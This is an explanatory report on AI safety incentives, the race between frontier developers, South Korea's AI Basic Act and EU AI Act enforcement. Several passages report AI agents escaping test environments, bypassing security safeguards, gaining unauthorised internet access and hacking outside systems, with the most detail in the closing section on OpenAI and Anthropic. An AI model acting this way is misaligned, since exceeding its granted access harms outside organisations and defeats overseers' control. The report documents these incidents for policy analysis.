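This is a chief executive's account of a successful strategy, and it does not name the companies or the practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruitment effect but notes that candidates may praise a practice because they think it will help them get hired, which could give rivals a false idea of how much it matters. He also considers Anthropic's idea of the top "woefully inadequate", so he doubts that racing towards it is worth the faster development that the race encourages.

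Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after it announced on 30 November that it had delayed training its next model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). This is weak evidence that investors did not object to the delay, because it covers one morning's trading in a company that had been listed for less than two weeks. Traders may also have been reacting to rumours that had circulated all weekend about a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

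Anthropic's stock market listing suggests that a reputation for safety may matter less to investors than the share price implied. The listing was the largest on record, even though several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in the preceding months and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared days earlier that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day trading began.

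Liability could provide a steadier incentive. Amodei wants new legislation to leave existing liability law intact, so that companies pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. In the externality example, if a court set reasonable care at $78 million of spending, the developer would have good reason to spend that much, because it would have to pay for all the harm if it spent less. But the court would have to know what counts as adequate safety, which is hard without settled ways to measure the risks. Amodei and Mowshowitz agree that liability is not enough without regulation.

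There is less public evidence on insurers. An insurer could give careless developers a reason to improve by charging them more, but it would first have to estimate the chance of events that have never happened.

### Ratings and testing time

Independent ratings let customers and employees compare companies. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published its latest AI Safety Index. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that seven experts graded nine companies and that Anthropic led in five of the six areas. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) nevertheless describes the industry as failing to deal with "existential" threats.

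A high rank in such an index means only that a developer scored better than others. The reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an American strike on a girls' school in Iran that killed around 120 people. According to Krishan, Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the company's system, and that even such a use would not cross Anthropic's red lines because a human made the final decision. A government choosing a supplier for its schools or hospitals would learn little from the ranking about whether it agreed with those red lines.

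The ratings also show that a good reputation has not stopped companies from weakening their promises. Krishan says the index found that companies had reversed their bans on military use and their positions on red lines. In the same week, NPR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that a third-party review found leading companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols. If customers and investors strongly rewarded such commitments, companies would have more reason to keep them.

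The time a company spends testing a model before release would be a more direct measure of competitive pressure, but developers do not report it in a standard form. In one case from 2026, a government added to that time. OpenAI opened its GPT-5.6 model to the public on 9 July. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, report that it had first limited the model to "trusted partners" because the American government asked for time to assess what the model could do. OpenAI might have tested the model for longer anyway, but there is no sign in this case that customers demanded the wait.

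### The calls to slow down in 2026

Employees of AI developers have made some of the clearest statements about competitive pressure. On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. The letter had 1,134 signatures that day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and later reached 1,171.

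The letter warns that automated AI research could speed up progress until people can no longer understand or control the results. It says that each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a coordinated slowdown possible, but they did not ask for an immediate pause. Scientific American reported that Anthropic had made a similar proposal earlier in the year for "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause development, and had said that a pause would hold only if all the leading developers took part.

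In September, before it had any such agreement, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that slowing down for safety makes a developer less competitive.

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei outlined legislation that would apply to every frontier company in the United States. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. They would also have to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models. The government could block a model's release, or even its training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

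The essay also calls for a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use a much more capable model to improve the next one. To slow the whole field, Amodei considered limiting the computing power that companies devote to AI research, or blocking models that reach dangerous abilities without matching safeguards. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei prefers the second method because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. Under such a law, a careful company would no longer lose ground to American rivals by waiting, because they would have to wait too.

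### What one company's delay achieved

Without waiting for Congress, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. The company wanted time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve its successors.

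*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is substantial relative to a lead that short, but a company that fears being overtaken can't slow down for much longer than its lead lasts, which limits what even a sincere developer will do alone.

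A model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, according to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is this small largely because the company can keep researching better methods while pretraining is on hold.

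Waiting periods do better in the group's model. If companies kept up a 14-day wait throughout the coming period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would delay it by about two months, generously assuming that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty. They also measure only delay, not what Anthropic's staff achieve in those six weeks. Better protection against theft could matter more to a host country than a few days' delay.

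Some readers doubted that the delay was a real sacrifice. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and needed its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another, RogerDearnaley, defended the company's refusal to stop altogether. Suppose it believes that powerful AI has an 80% chance of going well if it builds it first, but only 60% if a rival does. Stopping alone would then seem to make a good outcome less likely. But several companies can believe this about themselves at once, and each will carry on for the sake of safety.

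Lifland instead wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. He argues that making the risk very small would take years, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei objects to a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but both agree that one company's restraint is not enough.

### What would prove under-investment

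There is strong evidence that competition puts pressure on developers. More than a thousand of their employees have signed a statement describing it, the two companies that delayed training both admit that slowing down has disadvantages, and some safety policies allow weaker safeguards if a competitor takes the risk first. This does not prove that developers spend too little on safety, because a company might spend enough despite the pressure. A company might also spend too little even if it had no rivals.

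Proving that a developer spends too little on safety requires comparing its spending with what it should spend. In the externality example, that means knowing the size of the possible harm, its probability without safeguards, and how much safety spending reduces the risk. Nobody has reliable figures for these. Weakening a safety commitment doesn't prove under-investment either. Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment to pause in February, but moved more staff into safety work later that year.

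Accidents may suggest that developers spend too little on safety, but some risk would remain even at the ideal level of spending. Johnson reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from internal testing environments, and some hacked into real systems. Similar failures at several competing companies in one summer are harder to attribute to bad luck than a single failure would be, though they might reflect a problem that no one yet knows how to solve, regardless of spending.

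Anthropic's explanation for its delays comes closer to an admission. It said that its filters against misuse "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, and that its alignment and security fell short of what it wanted for the next generation. It had therefore improved its models' abilities faster than its protections. But it noticed the gap and held back, which the simplest models of a race between developers would not predict.

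Theory gives stronger grounds for expecting developers to spend too little on safety than for estimating the shortfall. A developer that doesn't bear all the losses from a failure will spend less than the public would want, unless it cares about outsiders for their own sake. The gap is probably wider for people in host countries, because they may find it harder to sue a foreign company. To measure the gap, a regulator would need records of each developer's safety spending, testing times and decisions about whether to delay releases. A company has little reason to volunteer these records if its rivals keep theirs private, but a law could require every developer to provide them.

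## What legal hold does a country have on a developer abroad?

A parliament in Chile or Kenya can order a developer in San Francisco to hand over its safety records, but the developer may ignore the order. International lawyers distinguish jurisdiction to prescribe, the power to make rules for someone, from jurisdiction to enforce, the power to compel obedience, for example by seizing money or closing an office.

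States have wide power to regulate foreign companies. The oldest basis is territory. A company that sells a chatbot subscription to someone in Chile is doing business in Chile, even if its computers are in Oregon. States also claim power over conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home. American courts did much to develop this doctrine, notably in a 1945 case about an international aluminium cartel, so the US government can't easily object to it in principle. South Korea's AI law relies on the same idea. 정 and 이 (2026), in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*, explain that the law applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, even if the company has no server or office in South Korea.

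A country's power to enforce its laws mostly stops at its border. In the Lotus case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. Chilean officials, for example, cannot search an office in San Francisco or freeze a Californian bank account. Without American help, they have to act on something in Chile, such as the developer's local income, its customers or the firms that carry its service.

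### Six levers, roughly from weakest to strongest

Information duties require a company to tell users or the government something, such as that a chatbot is a machine. They are easy to obey, so companies often comply without much threat. An expert on Chile told Schwab and colleagues that the national consumer agency had recommended openness about AI, and that industry at first resisted. Chatbots on Chilean commercial sites now identify themselves as AI. A duty to disclose a model's test results is much more demanding, and a company with no presence in the country has less reason to comply.

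A local representative is a person or firm in the country that deals with the authorities on the company's behalf. The regulator can send legal papers to the representative and question them. The arrangement works better if the law treats the representative's failures as the company's own. But a company that ignores the country's other rules can also ignore the duty to appoint one.

Fines are easy to collect from a company with a local bank account. Courts generally refuse to collect another country's fines, so a company with no local assets pays mainly because it wants to keep selling there. Suppose obeying a rule costs a developer $8 million a year, and the country brings in $5 million a year in profit before that cost. If the expected fine is $1 million, the developer will break the rule and pay. If the government raises the fine to $20 million, the developer will leave. No fine can make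 it comply, because obeying costs more than the market is worth. The same $20 million fine would make the developer comply in a country that brings in $50 million a year.

People harmed by an AI model can seek compensation from its developer in their local courts. Courts in many countries, including most American states, will enforce a foreign judgment for compensation if the foreign court had jurisdiction and followed a fair procedure. A successful claimant may therefore reach assets in California that a foreign regulator cannot. But the claimant must first prove that the model caused the harm, and the developer's terms of service may require disputes to go to arbitration or to a court in its home country. Consumer law in some countries overrides such terms.

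Procurement conditions work because the government controls the payment. In Japan, a 2026 guideline requires companies that supply generative AI to government bodies to pass checks before release and again after a major update to the model. New South Wales, Australia, requires its agencies to assess whether an AI system resists being shut down or deceives people. A foreign developer has to meet such conditions only if it wants the contract, and the conditions don't protect people who use the same model for personal use.

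A government can block a service even if the developer has no money or staff in the country. It orders local network operators, app stores or payment companies, which have licences and assets to lose, to cut off the service. Several governments have used this power against AI chatbots. The threat of blocking also makes other legal measures easier to enforce, since a company that refuses to pay a fine may lose access to the market. But blocking hurts residents who depend on the tool, so a government may hesitate to use it over an unpaid fine or a missing document.

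Open-weight models weaken most of these levers because people can run copies that the developer doesn't control. A virtual private network (VPN) creates a different problem by routing a user's traffic through a server in another country, so the user appears to the service to be there.

| Lever | Effect of open-weight models | Effect of VPNs |
|---|---|---|
| Information duties | Whoever runs a copy can remove labels and warnings | Users may receive the version meant for another country |
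| Local representative | The representative has no control over copies that others run | Hidden users may not count towards a threshold for appointing one |
| Fines | A developer that gives its model away may earn nothing locally, so it has little to lose | The regulator may struggle to prove how many residents the company serves |
| Liability | The person who altered or ran the model may be responsible, and may be anonymous | The company can argue that it excluded the country and the user got around the restriction |
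| Procurement | Little, because an agency can test the copy it plans to use | Almost none |
| Blocking | Downloaded copies keep working | Users can reach the service through another country |

### What twenty jurisdictions have put into law

Schwab and colleagues surveyed 20 middle powers to find out which of these powers they have used on general-purpose AI. The sample covers the European Union, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Switzerland in Europe; South Korea, Japan, Taiwan, Singapore and India in Asia; Israel and the United Arab Emirates in the Middle East; Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa in Africa; Brazil, Chile and Peru in Latin America; and Canada and Australia. They chose the sample for regional spread and for the languages they could read, so the results don't represent every middle power.

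Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators. They kept a document if it defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or if it addressed a risk specific to such systems. They excluded defence and national security, court decisions and companies' voluntary commitments. This left 101 documents, including statutes, official guidance, national strategies and pending bills.

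The researchers then split the documents into individual provisions, and recorded who had to act, how binding the duty was and what happened if nobody obeyed. They looked for four kinds of provision:

- assessment of large-scale risks
- evaluation of models or verification of claims about them
- prohibitions and monitoring for breaches
- reporting of serious incidents

The data contain 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences, which were recorded when a complete search found nothing in one of these areas. Anthropic's Claude helped code about four-fifths of the records, but a researcher checked each one against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction.

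Of the 382 provisions, 85 (22%) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these, Brazil 18, the UK 12 and South Korea 8. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own, although EU law directly binds two of them, France and Germany. Of the 20 binding documents, 15 do not define the general-purpose AI they apply to. Eleven jurisdictions have at least one provision in each of the four areas, but only the EU, the UK, Australia, Japan and Brazil have more than one in each.

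The gap between how many provisions exist and how many are binding is clearest in evaluation. The survey found 136 provisions on evaluation or verification across sixteen jurisdictions, but only six are binding. Two of those six apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's law. However, according to the paper's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU places a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, so the number is either one or two. Ninety of the 136 provisions allow self-assessment and only thirty allow assessment by an independent third party, with some allowing both. Most provisions do not specify what a model would have to do to pass.

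The other areas have similar weaknesses. Of 127 prohibitions, 90 concern how people use AI, 24 what a system can do and 13 harmful results. More than half do not specify who should look for breaches. Ten jurisdictions have no rule of their own requiring serious incidents to be reported, and no law in force outside the EU requires model providers to report them. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute, for instance, tests models that companies choose to submit and cannot order changes to them.

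These figures describe written rules, not how companies behave. An expert on Japan told the researchers that companies there treat ministry guidance as binding, although the survey records no binding provision for Japan. In the Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance risks its licence. The 22% may therefore understate the pressure on local firms, but a foreign developer that needs neither a local licence nor a ministry's goodwill has less reason to treat guidance as binding.

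### Why duties fall on deployers

A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, such as a bank with an automated help desk. Deployers are easier to regulate because governments already supervise them. The survey lists 144 public bodies with some role in governing AI, and about four in five existed before they took on that role. A financial supervisor knows which banks it licenses, inspects them regularly and can punish them. It can extend its existing rules to AI without having to wait for a new law or pursue a company overseas.

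Among the evaluation provisions, 43 apply to deployers and 40 to providers, but many of those for providers are not binding because they are guidance or unpassed bills. Britain's twelve binding provisions are all in two laws, one on online safety and one on crime and policing, and none of the twelve places a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. Across all the jurisdictions, 25 of the 97 sector-specific provisions apply to providers. Only four of those 25 concern evaluation of the general-purpose model itself, and no regulator can enforce any of the four.

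Rules for deployers can still affect a developer indirectly. The Emirati central bank expects licensed institutions to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. A large bank can refuse to buy from a developer that won't cooperate. A small school or clinic has much less bargaining power, and may have to accept the developer's terms or do without the product.

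Reporting duties borrowed from other laws also keep their original triggers. One duty applies when a payment looks suspicious, another when someone loses or exposes personal data. If a model gives dangerous advice without causing either, there may be no duty to report it, however serious the harm. And no single deployer or supervisor is responsible for noticing when the same failure occurs in banks, hospitals and schools.

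### South Korea's AI Framework Act

South Korea has tried to regulate developers directly. Its parliament passed the AI Framework Act, also called the AI Basic Act, in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) describes it as the first general AI law to come fully into force. Park, a law professor, also sat on the presidential council that has called for amendments, so he writes as a critic involved in the dispute.

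The Act covers "AI business operators", which include companies that develop AI or offer products or services based on it. They must tell users when a product relies on generative AI and label its output. Further duties apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could seriously affect life, safety or basic rights in listed areas such as hiring, medical devices and energy. The science ministry has read this category narrowly, excluding many systems that leave the decision to a person. It has acknowledged that few current uses qualify apart from highly automated vehicles.

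The safety duties for the most powerful systems apply only if a system meets three conditions:

- its training used at least 10²⁶ computing operations
- it uses state-of-the-art technology
- its risks could have broad and significant effects on life, safety or basic rights

The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk at 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the Korean threshold for safety duties. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would face that presumption in the EU but would not be subject to the Korean duties. Operators of systems above the Korean threshold must identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, monitor and respond to accidents, and report to the ministry on how they have done so.

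When Park wrote, no Korean model had reached the threshold. Epoch AI estimated that two American models had exceeded it, xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10²⁶ and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 3.8 × 10²⁶. The Act's strictest duties therefore seemed likely to apply only to foreign companies. The threshold can also miss highly capable models, because developers now get more from the same amount of training and a model's abilities now depend partly on how much computing power it uses while answering. Park wants the government to reconsider the threshold.

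South Korea also departs from the usual focus on deployers. To avoid burdening every industry, the ministry's guidelines exclude businesses that use AI internally and move many of their duties to developers and distributors. Park gives the example of a hiring tool that one firm builds, another resells, and an employer uses to screen a job applicant. EU law places duties on the builder and the employer to protect the applicant. Under the Korean guidelines, the builder and the reseller mainly have to protect the employer, because the employer counts as the "user". Only the provision on impact assessment clearly protects the applicant, and ignoring it carries no fine. However, the guidelines recommend considering people like the applicant, and the courts don't have to follow the ministry's interpretation.

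Open-weight models make this even harder. The guidelines expect developers to give information and training to the companies that build on their systems. Park points out that this is difficult when anyone can download a model from a public repository, since the developer may not know who those companies are.

#### Representatives and penalties

A foreign AI company with no address or place of business in South Korea must appoint a local representative if it meets any one of four tests:

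- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year, or about $750 million
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won in the previous year, or about $7.5 million
- an average of at least one million Korean users a day in the last three months of the previous year
- an earlier fine for disobeying an order under the Act

*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, published in September 2025 by the American technology think tank ITIF, argued for replacing the revenue and user tests with one that triggers oversight when a system is designated high-impact. That would tie the duty more closely to risk. But because the ministry reads "high-impact" narrowly, the change would probably leave the government without a local contact for most foreign chatbots.

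The representative submits safety reports, asks the ministry to confirm whether a system is high-impact, and helps with the company's duties for such systems, including keeping documents accurate. If the representative breaks the law while doing these tasks, the Act treats the company as responsible. A company that does not appoint a representative faces a fine of 20 million won, or about $15,000, however many times it has broken the rule.

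The maximum fine under South Korea's AI Basic Act is 30 million won, a little over $20,000. For a company that just meets the AI revenue threshold, that is 0.3% of its yearly AI revenue. According to Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026), the ministry can fine a company for breaking the rules on high-impact AI only after the company disobeys a corrective order. A more serious threat is the ministry's power, described in Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), to suspend a service that endangers safety. If a foreign company ignored a suspension order, the government would probably need local networks or app stores to carry it out.

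The law also offers little to people who suffer harm. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (김, November 2026) reports a lawyer's criticism that it remains unclear who has which duties, and that the law lacks adequate procedures for deciding responsibility and compensating victims when an AI system acting on its own causes an accident.

#### Enforcement so far

The ministry announced a one-year grace period for investigations and fines, except in serious cases such as deaths or human rights abuses. The lack of threatened penalties may help explain why foreign companies were slow to register the representatives the Act requires. In August 2026, more than six months after the Act took effect, only Anthropic had registered one, according to *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐* (이, 2026). The ministry was already in working contact with foreign companies and planned to find out why they had delayed and press them to register.

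Anthropic had also opened an office in Seoul in June. *앤트로픽, 한국 법인 본격 가동* (이, 2026) reported that the company called South Korea one of its fastest-growing markets and planned a local team for sales, engineering, policy and operations. Ordinary business growth can thus bring staff and assets into a country whose government could not easily demand them by law. A smaller or poorer country is less likely to get such an office.

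The grace period ends in January 2027, but *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”* (김, 2026) reports that the Korea Enterprises Federation, which represents employers, wanted a longer one, arguing that the government should not fine companies before settling the detailed standards. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선* (김, 2026) reports that the national AI strategy committee decided in November to amend the Act and other existing laws before writing new ones. According to *AI기본법 '용어 정비·최소규제 유지' 가닥* (박, 2026), a ministry study group has since drafted a revision that would keep regulation of general-purpose AI to a minimum.

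Foreign companies have contributed to this caution. In 2025, the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked the government not to require outside certification and to apply the high-impact rules to finished systems instead of models. Park says the government weighed such requests carefully because of its alliance with the United States, possible trade disputes and its need for access to American technology.

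A second law may give South Korea a firmer hold on foreign developers. From 21 January 2027, its e-commerce law will require large foreign platforms to appoint representatives to handle consumer disputes and official inquiries. Lee (2026), in *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule*, reports that the Fair Trade Commission, the consumer and competition regulator, has discussed the rule with OpenAI. The rule covers any company with one million Korean users a month, a much lower threshold than the AI law's one million a day. The commission will give companies three months to adjust, but they must still appoint a representative by the deadline, and it promises to investigate those that don't.

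### Should middle powers give up on developers?

Anton Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that middle powers cannot constrain how American and Chinese companies develop frontier AI, and lose influence by trying. He accepts that setting conditions for entry to a country's own market is legally different from regulating development abroad, but thinks the distinction makes little practical difference. If a company cannot give up a market or build a separate product for it, the conditions of entry in effect regulate how the company develops its AI.

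Leicht expects such rules to fail once they become expensive. A developer can use its economic weight and ask the American government to intervene, leaving the foreign government to fear retaliation. Earlier technology laws, such as the EU's data-protection rules, became established when few politicians were paying attention, but AI now gets attention from presidents and voters. "The heyday of governing the US from outside its borders is over," Leicht writes, and he doubts that a Democratic administration would change this.

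Leicht also thinks that governments have limited influence over Washington, and that if they use it on frontier regulation, they cannot use it for their own security or economy. He wants campaigners to help middle powers prepare for AI that others build, for instance by strengthening defences against criminals who use it and protecting workers from a shift of income to American companies. Leicht and Ball (2026) similarly argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

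Schwab and colleagues reply that these countries have largely taken this advice already, since most of their rules concern procurement, public services, online platforms and supervised firms. They see this as a choice of what to govern, not necessarily a failed attempt to regulate models. They also argue that countries can close some gaps without a treaty. Many already have bodies that evaluate AI, and could pass laws that attach consequences to the findings.

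The data only partly support the first reply. Leicht's programme is mostly about preparing defences and adapting economies, but the survey excludes national security and measures to share AI's benefits. A country might have many rules for deployers and still have done little of what he recommends. The survey shows that few middle powers have tried to bind developers, but not whether they would succeed, because it did not cover whether companies obey.

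Leicht's objection also applies to the proposal to give evaluation bodies more power. A country can ban the sale of a model that fails a national test, but the test requires access to the model, and a developer might withhold its product from that country rather than grant access. That threat is stronger against a small market than a large one. Leicht's case is weaker against duties that cost a developer little, such as labelling or naming a representative, because the company has less reason to ask Washington for help.

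His line between development and deployment is also less clear when one company does both. OpenAI trains its models and runs ChatGPT, so a national rule on how chatbots treat children applies to OpenAI as ChatGPT's operator. The company might comply by adding an age check or a filter in one country, without changing the underlying model. Regulating deployment can therefore still mean regulating a foreign developer, particularly for the everyday harms that frontier safety frameworks leave out.

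South Korea's experience so far fits Leicht's prediction. Fines are low, the ministry is cautious, and only one representative had been registered by August. But the government chose not to use most of its penalties during the first year, so foreign developers have not yet had to decide whether to obey or resist the Act.

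## What has the European Union gained by writing safety policies into law?

The European Union has gone further than South Korea. Its AI Act places safety duties directly on the companies that build the most capable models, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine companies that ignore them. Only the Commission's AI Office may enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), so a developer in San Francisco deals with one regulator instead of one in each of the 27 member states.

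### Which companies the rules cover

The Act defines general-purpose models by their "significant generality", and the Commission's July 2025 guidelines add a rough numerical test. A model normally qualifies if its training used more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

The provider is the company that develops such a model, or has someone develop it, and offers it in the EU under its own name. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the location of the company's headquarters makes no difference. Under Article 54, a provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU, unless the provider gives the model away under an open licence and the model poses no systemic risk.

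A company that adapts someone else's model usually doesn't become a provider. The guidelines treat it as one only if the adaptation took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 10²⁵ additional operations, which very few companies could afford. A tutoring firm that adjusts a large model for schools therefore isn't subject to these rules, and the original developer remains responsible for the model.

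### Two levels of duty

The Act asks a little of every provider and much more of those whose models could cause harm on a large scale.

| Article | Who must comply | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 53 | Every provider | Keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data |
| 52 | Providers of models that reach the systemic-risk threshold | Notify the Commission within two weeks |
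| 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and attack |

Open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties in Article 53 if their models pose no systemic risk. According to EU Reporter (2025), companies have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before 2 August 2025 comply.

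The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, but the provider may argue that the model is exceptionally safe despite its size. The Commission may also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as the number of registered users. A panel of independent experts can prompt such a designation by majority vote, as the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act explains in *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

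In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission lists the systemic risks that providers must address, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The last two go beyond the catastrophic risks in Anthropic's scaling policy, though the list would probably still not cover bad dieting advice to one teenager.

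### How a company's framework becomes evidence

Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks without specifying how. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Providers can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must meet the underlying legal duties either way.

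The safety chapter gives a legal use to the frontier safety framework, which developers had invented for themselves. A signatory writes a framework and sends it to the AI Office. For each model, it identifies the systemic risks, tests for them, and compares the results with risk levels it defined in advance. It then submits a report on the model, normally before release. It must also let independent outsiders evaluate the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory cannot find a qualified evaluator.

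Signatories promise to continue developing or releasing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Unlike OpenAI's and Anthropic's own policies, the Code does not refer to competitors when it states this condition. Under the Code, a signatory would have trouble justifying the release of an unacceptably risky model on the grounds that a careless competitor was close behind.

Each company still decides how much risk is acceptable, so the Code does not set a common limit. But the AI Office can now read the company's reasoning, ask for the evidence and conclude that the assessment does not satisfy Article 55. Before the Act, a foreign regulator that found a framework inadequate could only object.

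### Who signed, and what happens to those who did not

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese developers, which is an important gap because Chinese companies release most of the strongest open-weight models.

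Euronews (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign the Code and criticised the rules for stifling innovation. Meta is still bound by the Act and, like any company outside the Code, has to show by other adequate means that it meets the same legal duties. The Commission also warns non-signatories in its guidelines to expect more requests for information and to provide more detail in reply.

Signing the Code does not guarantee that a company has complied. A signatory can point to the Code when the AI Office asks how it meets its obligations, but the office can still find that the company broke a promise or carried it out badly. The main benefit of signing is that the company knows in advance what kind of evidence the office will accept.

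### The powers that began in August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not punish providers that ignored their duties. During that time, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff questioned providers about their methods. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these talks as the Commission's "first tool of choice" and says that they will continue. The Commission may use its formal powers where talks are not enough.

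Under Article 91, the AI Office can first require a provider to hand over documents and information. If these are insufficient, or the expert panel raises an alert about systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint experts to do so, with access that can include source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can order the provider to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it.

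Before giving such an order, the Commission can open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that would deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, under which companies often promise to change their conduct to end an investigation. This power would let the EU make a voluntary safety promise enforceable without first proving that the company had broken the law.

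Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million ceiling applies to companies with turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent, Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion. A company can also be fined just for withholding information or access. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% for this, but Article 101 applies the 3% ceiling to both.

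These sums are far larger than South Korea's fines, but a large developer might still find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would face a fine of at most €600 million, which is less than it would spend on a rule that costs €1 billion a year to follow. The Commission can also remove a model from a market of about 450 million people, which gives a developer a stronger reason to comply if it believes the Commission would use that power.

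### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Some reports give 1 September, the date the Commission publicly confirmed the requests, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

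More than 30 companies received an EU information request. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they are in the United States, Europe and Asia. The European Commission did not name them but said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that some developers received no safety questions at this stage because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

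Mätzler describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. In its August letters, the office assumed that providers had used the one-year grace period to work out whether their models posed systemic risk, prepare their documents, appoint a representative and either sign the Code or find another way to comply.

### The agents that broke out

The most serious questions concern two sets of incidents from July 2026. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic said its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests that should have kept them away from real systems. In both cases the models were acting as agents, which means they carried out long series of actions on computers without a person approving each one.

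*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. By October, OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations that its agents might have entered their systems. Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. It blamed a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner for giving the models internet access.

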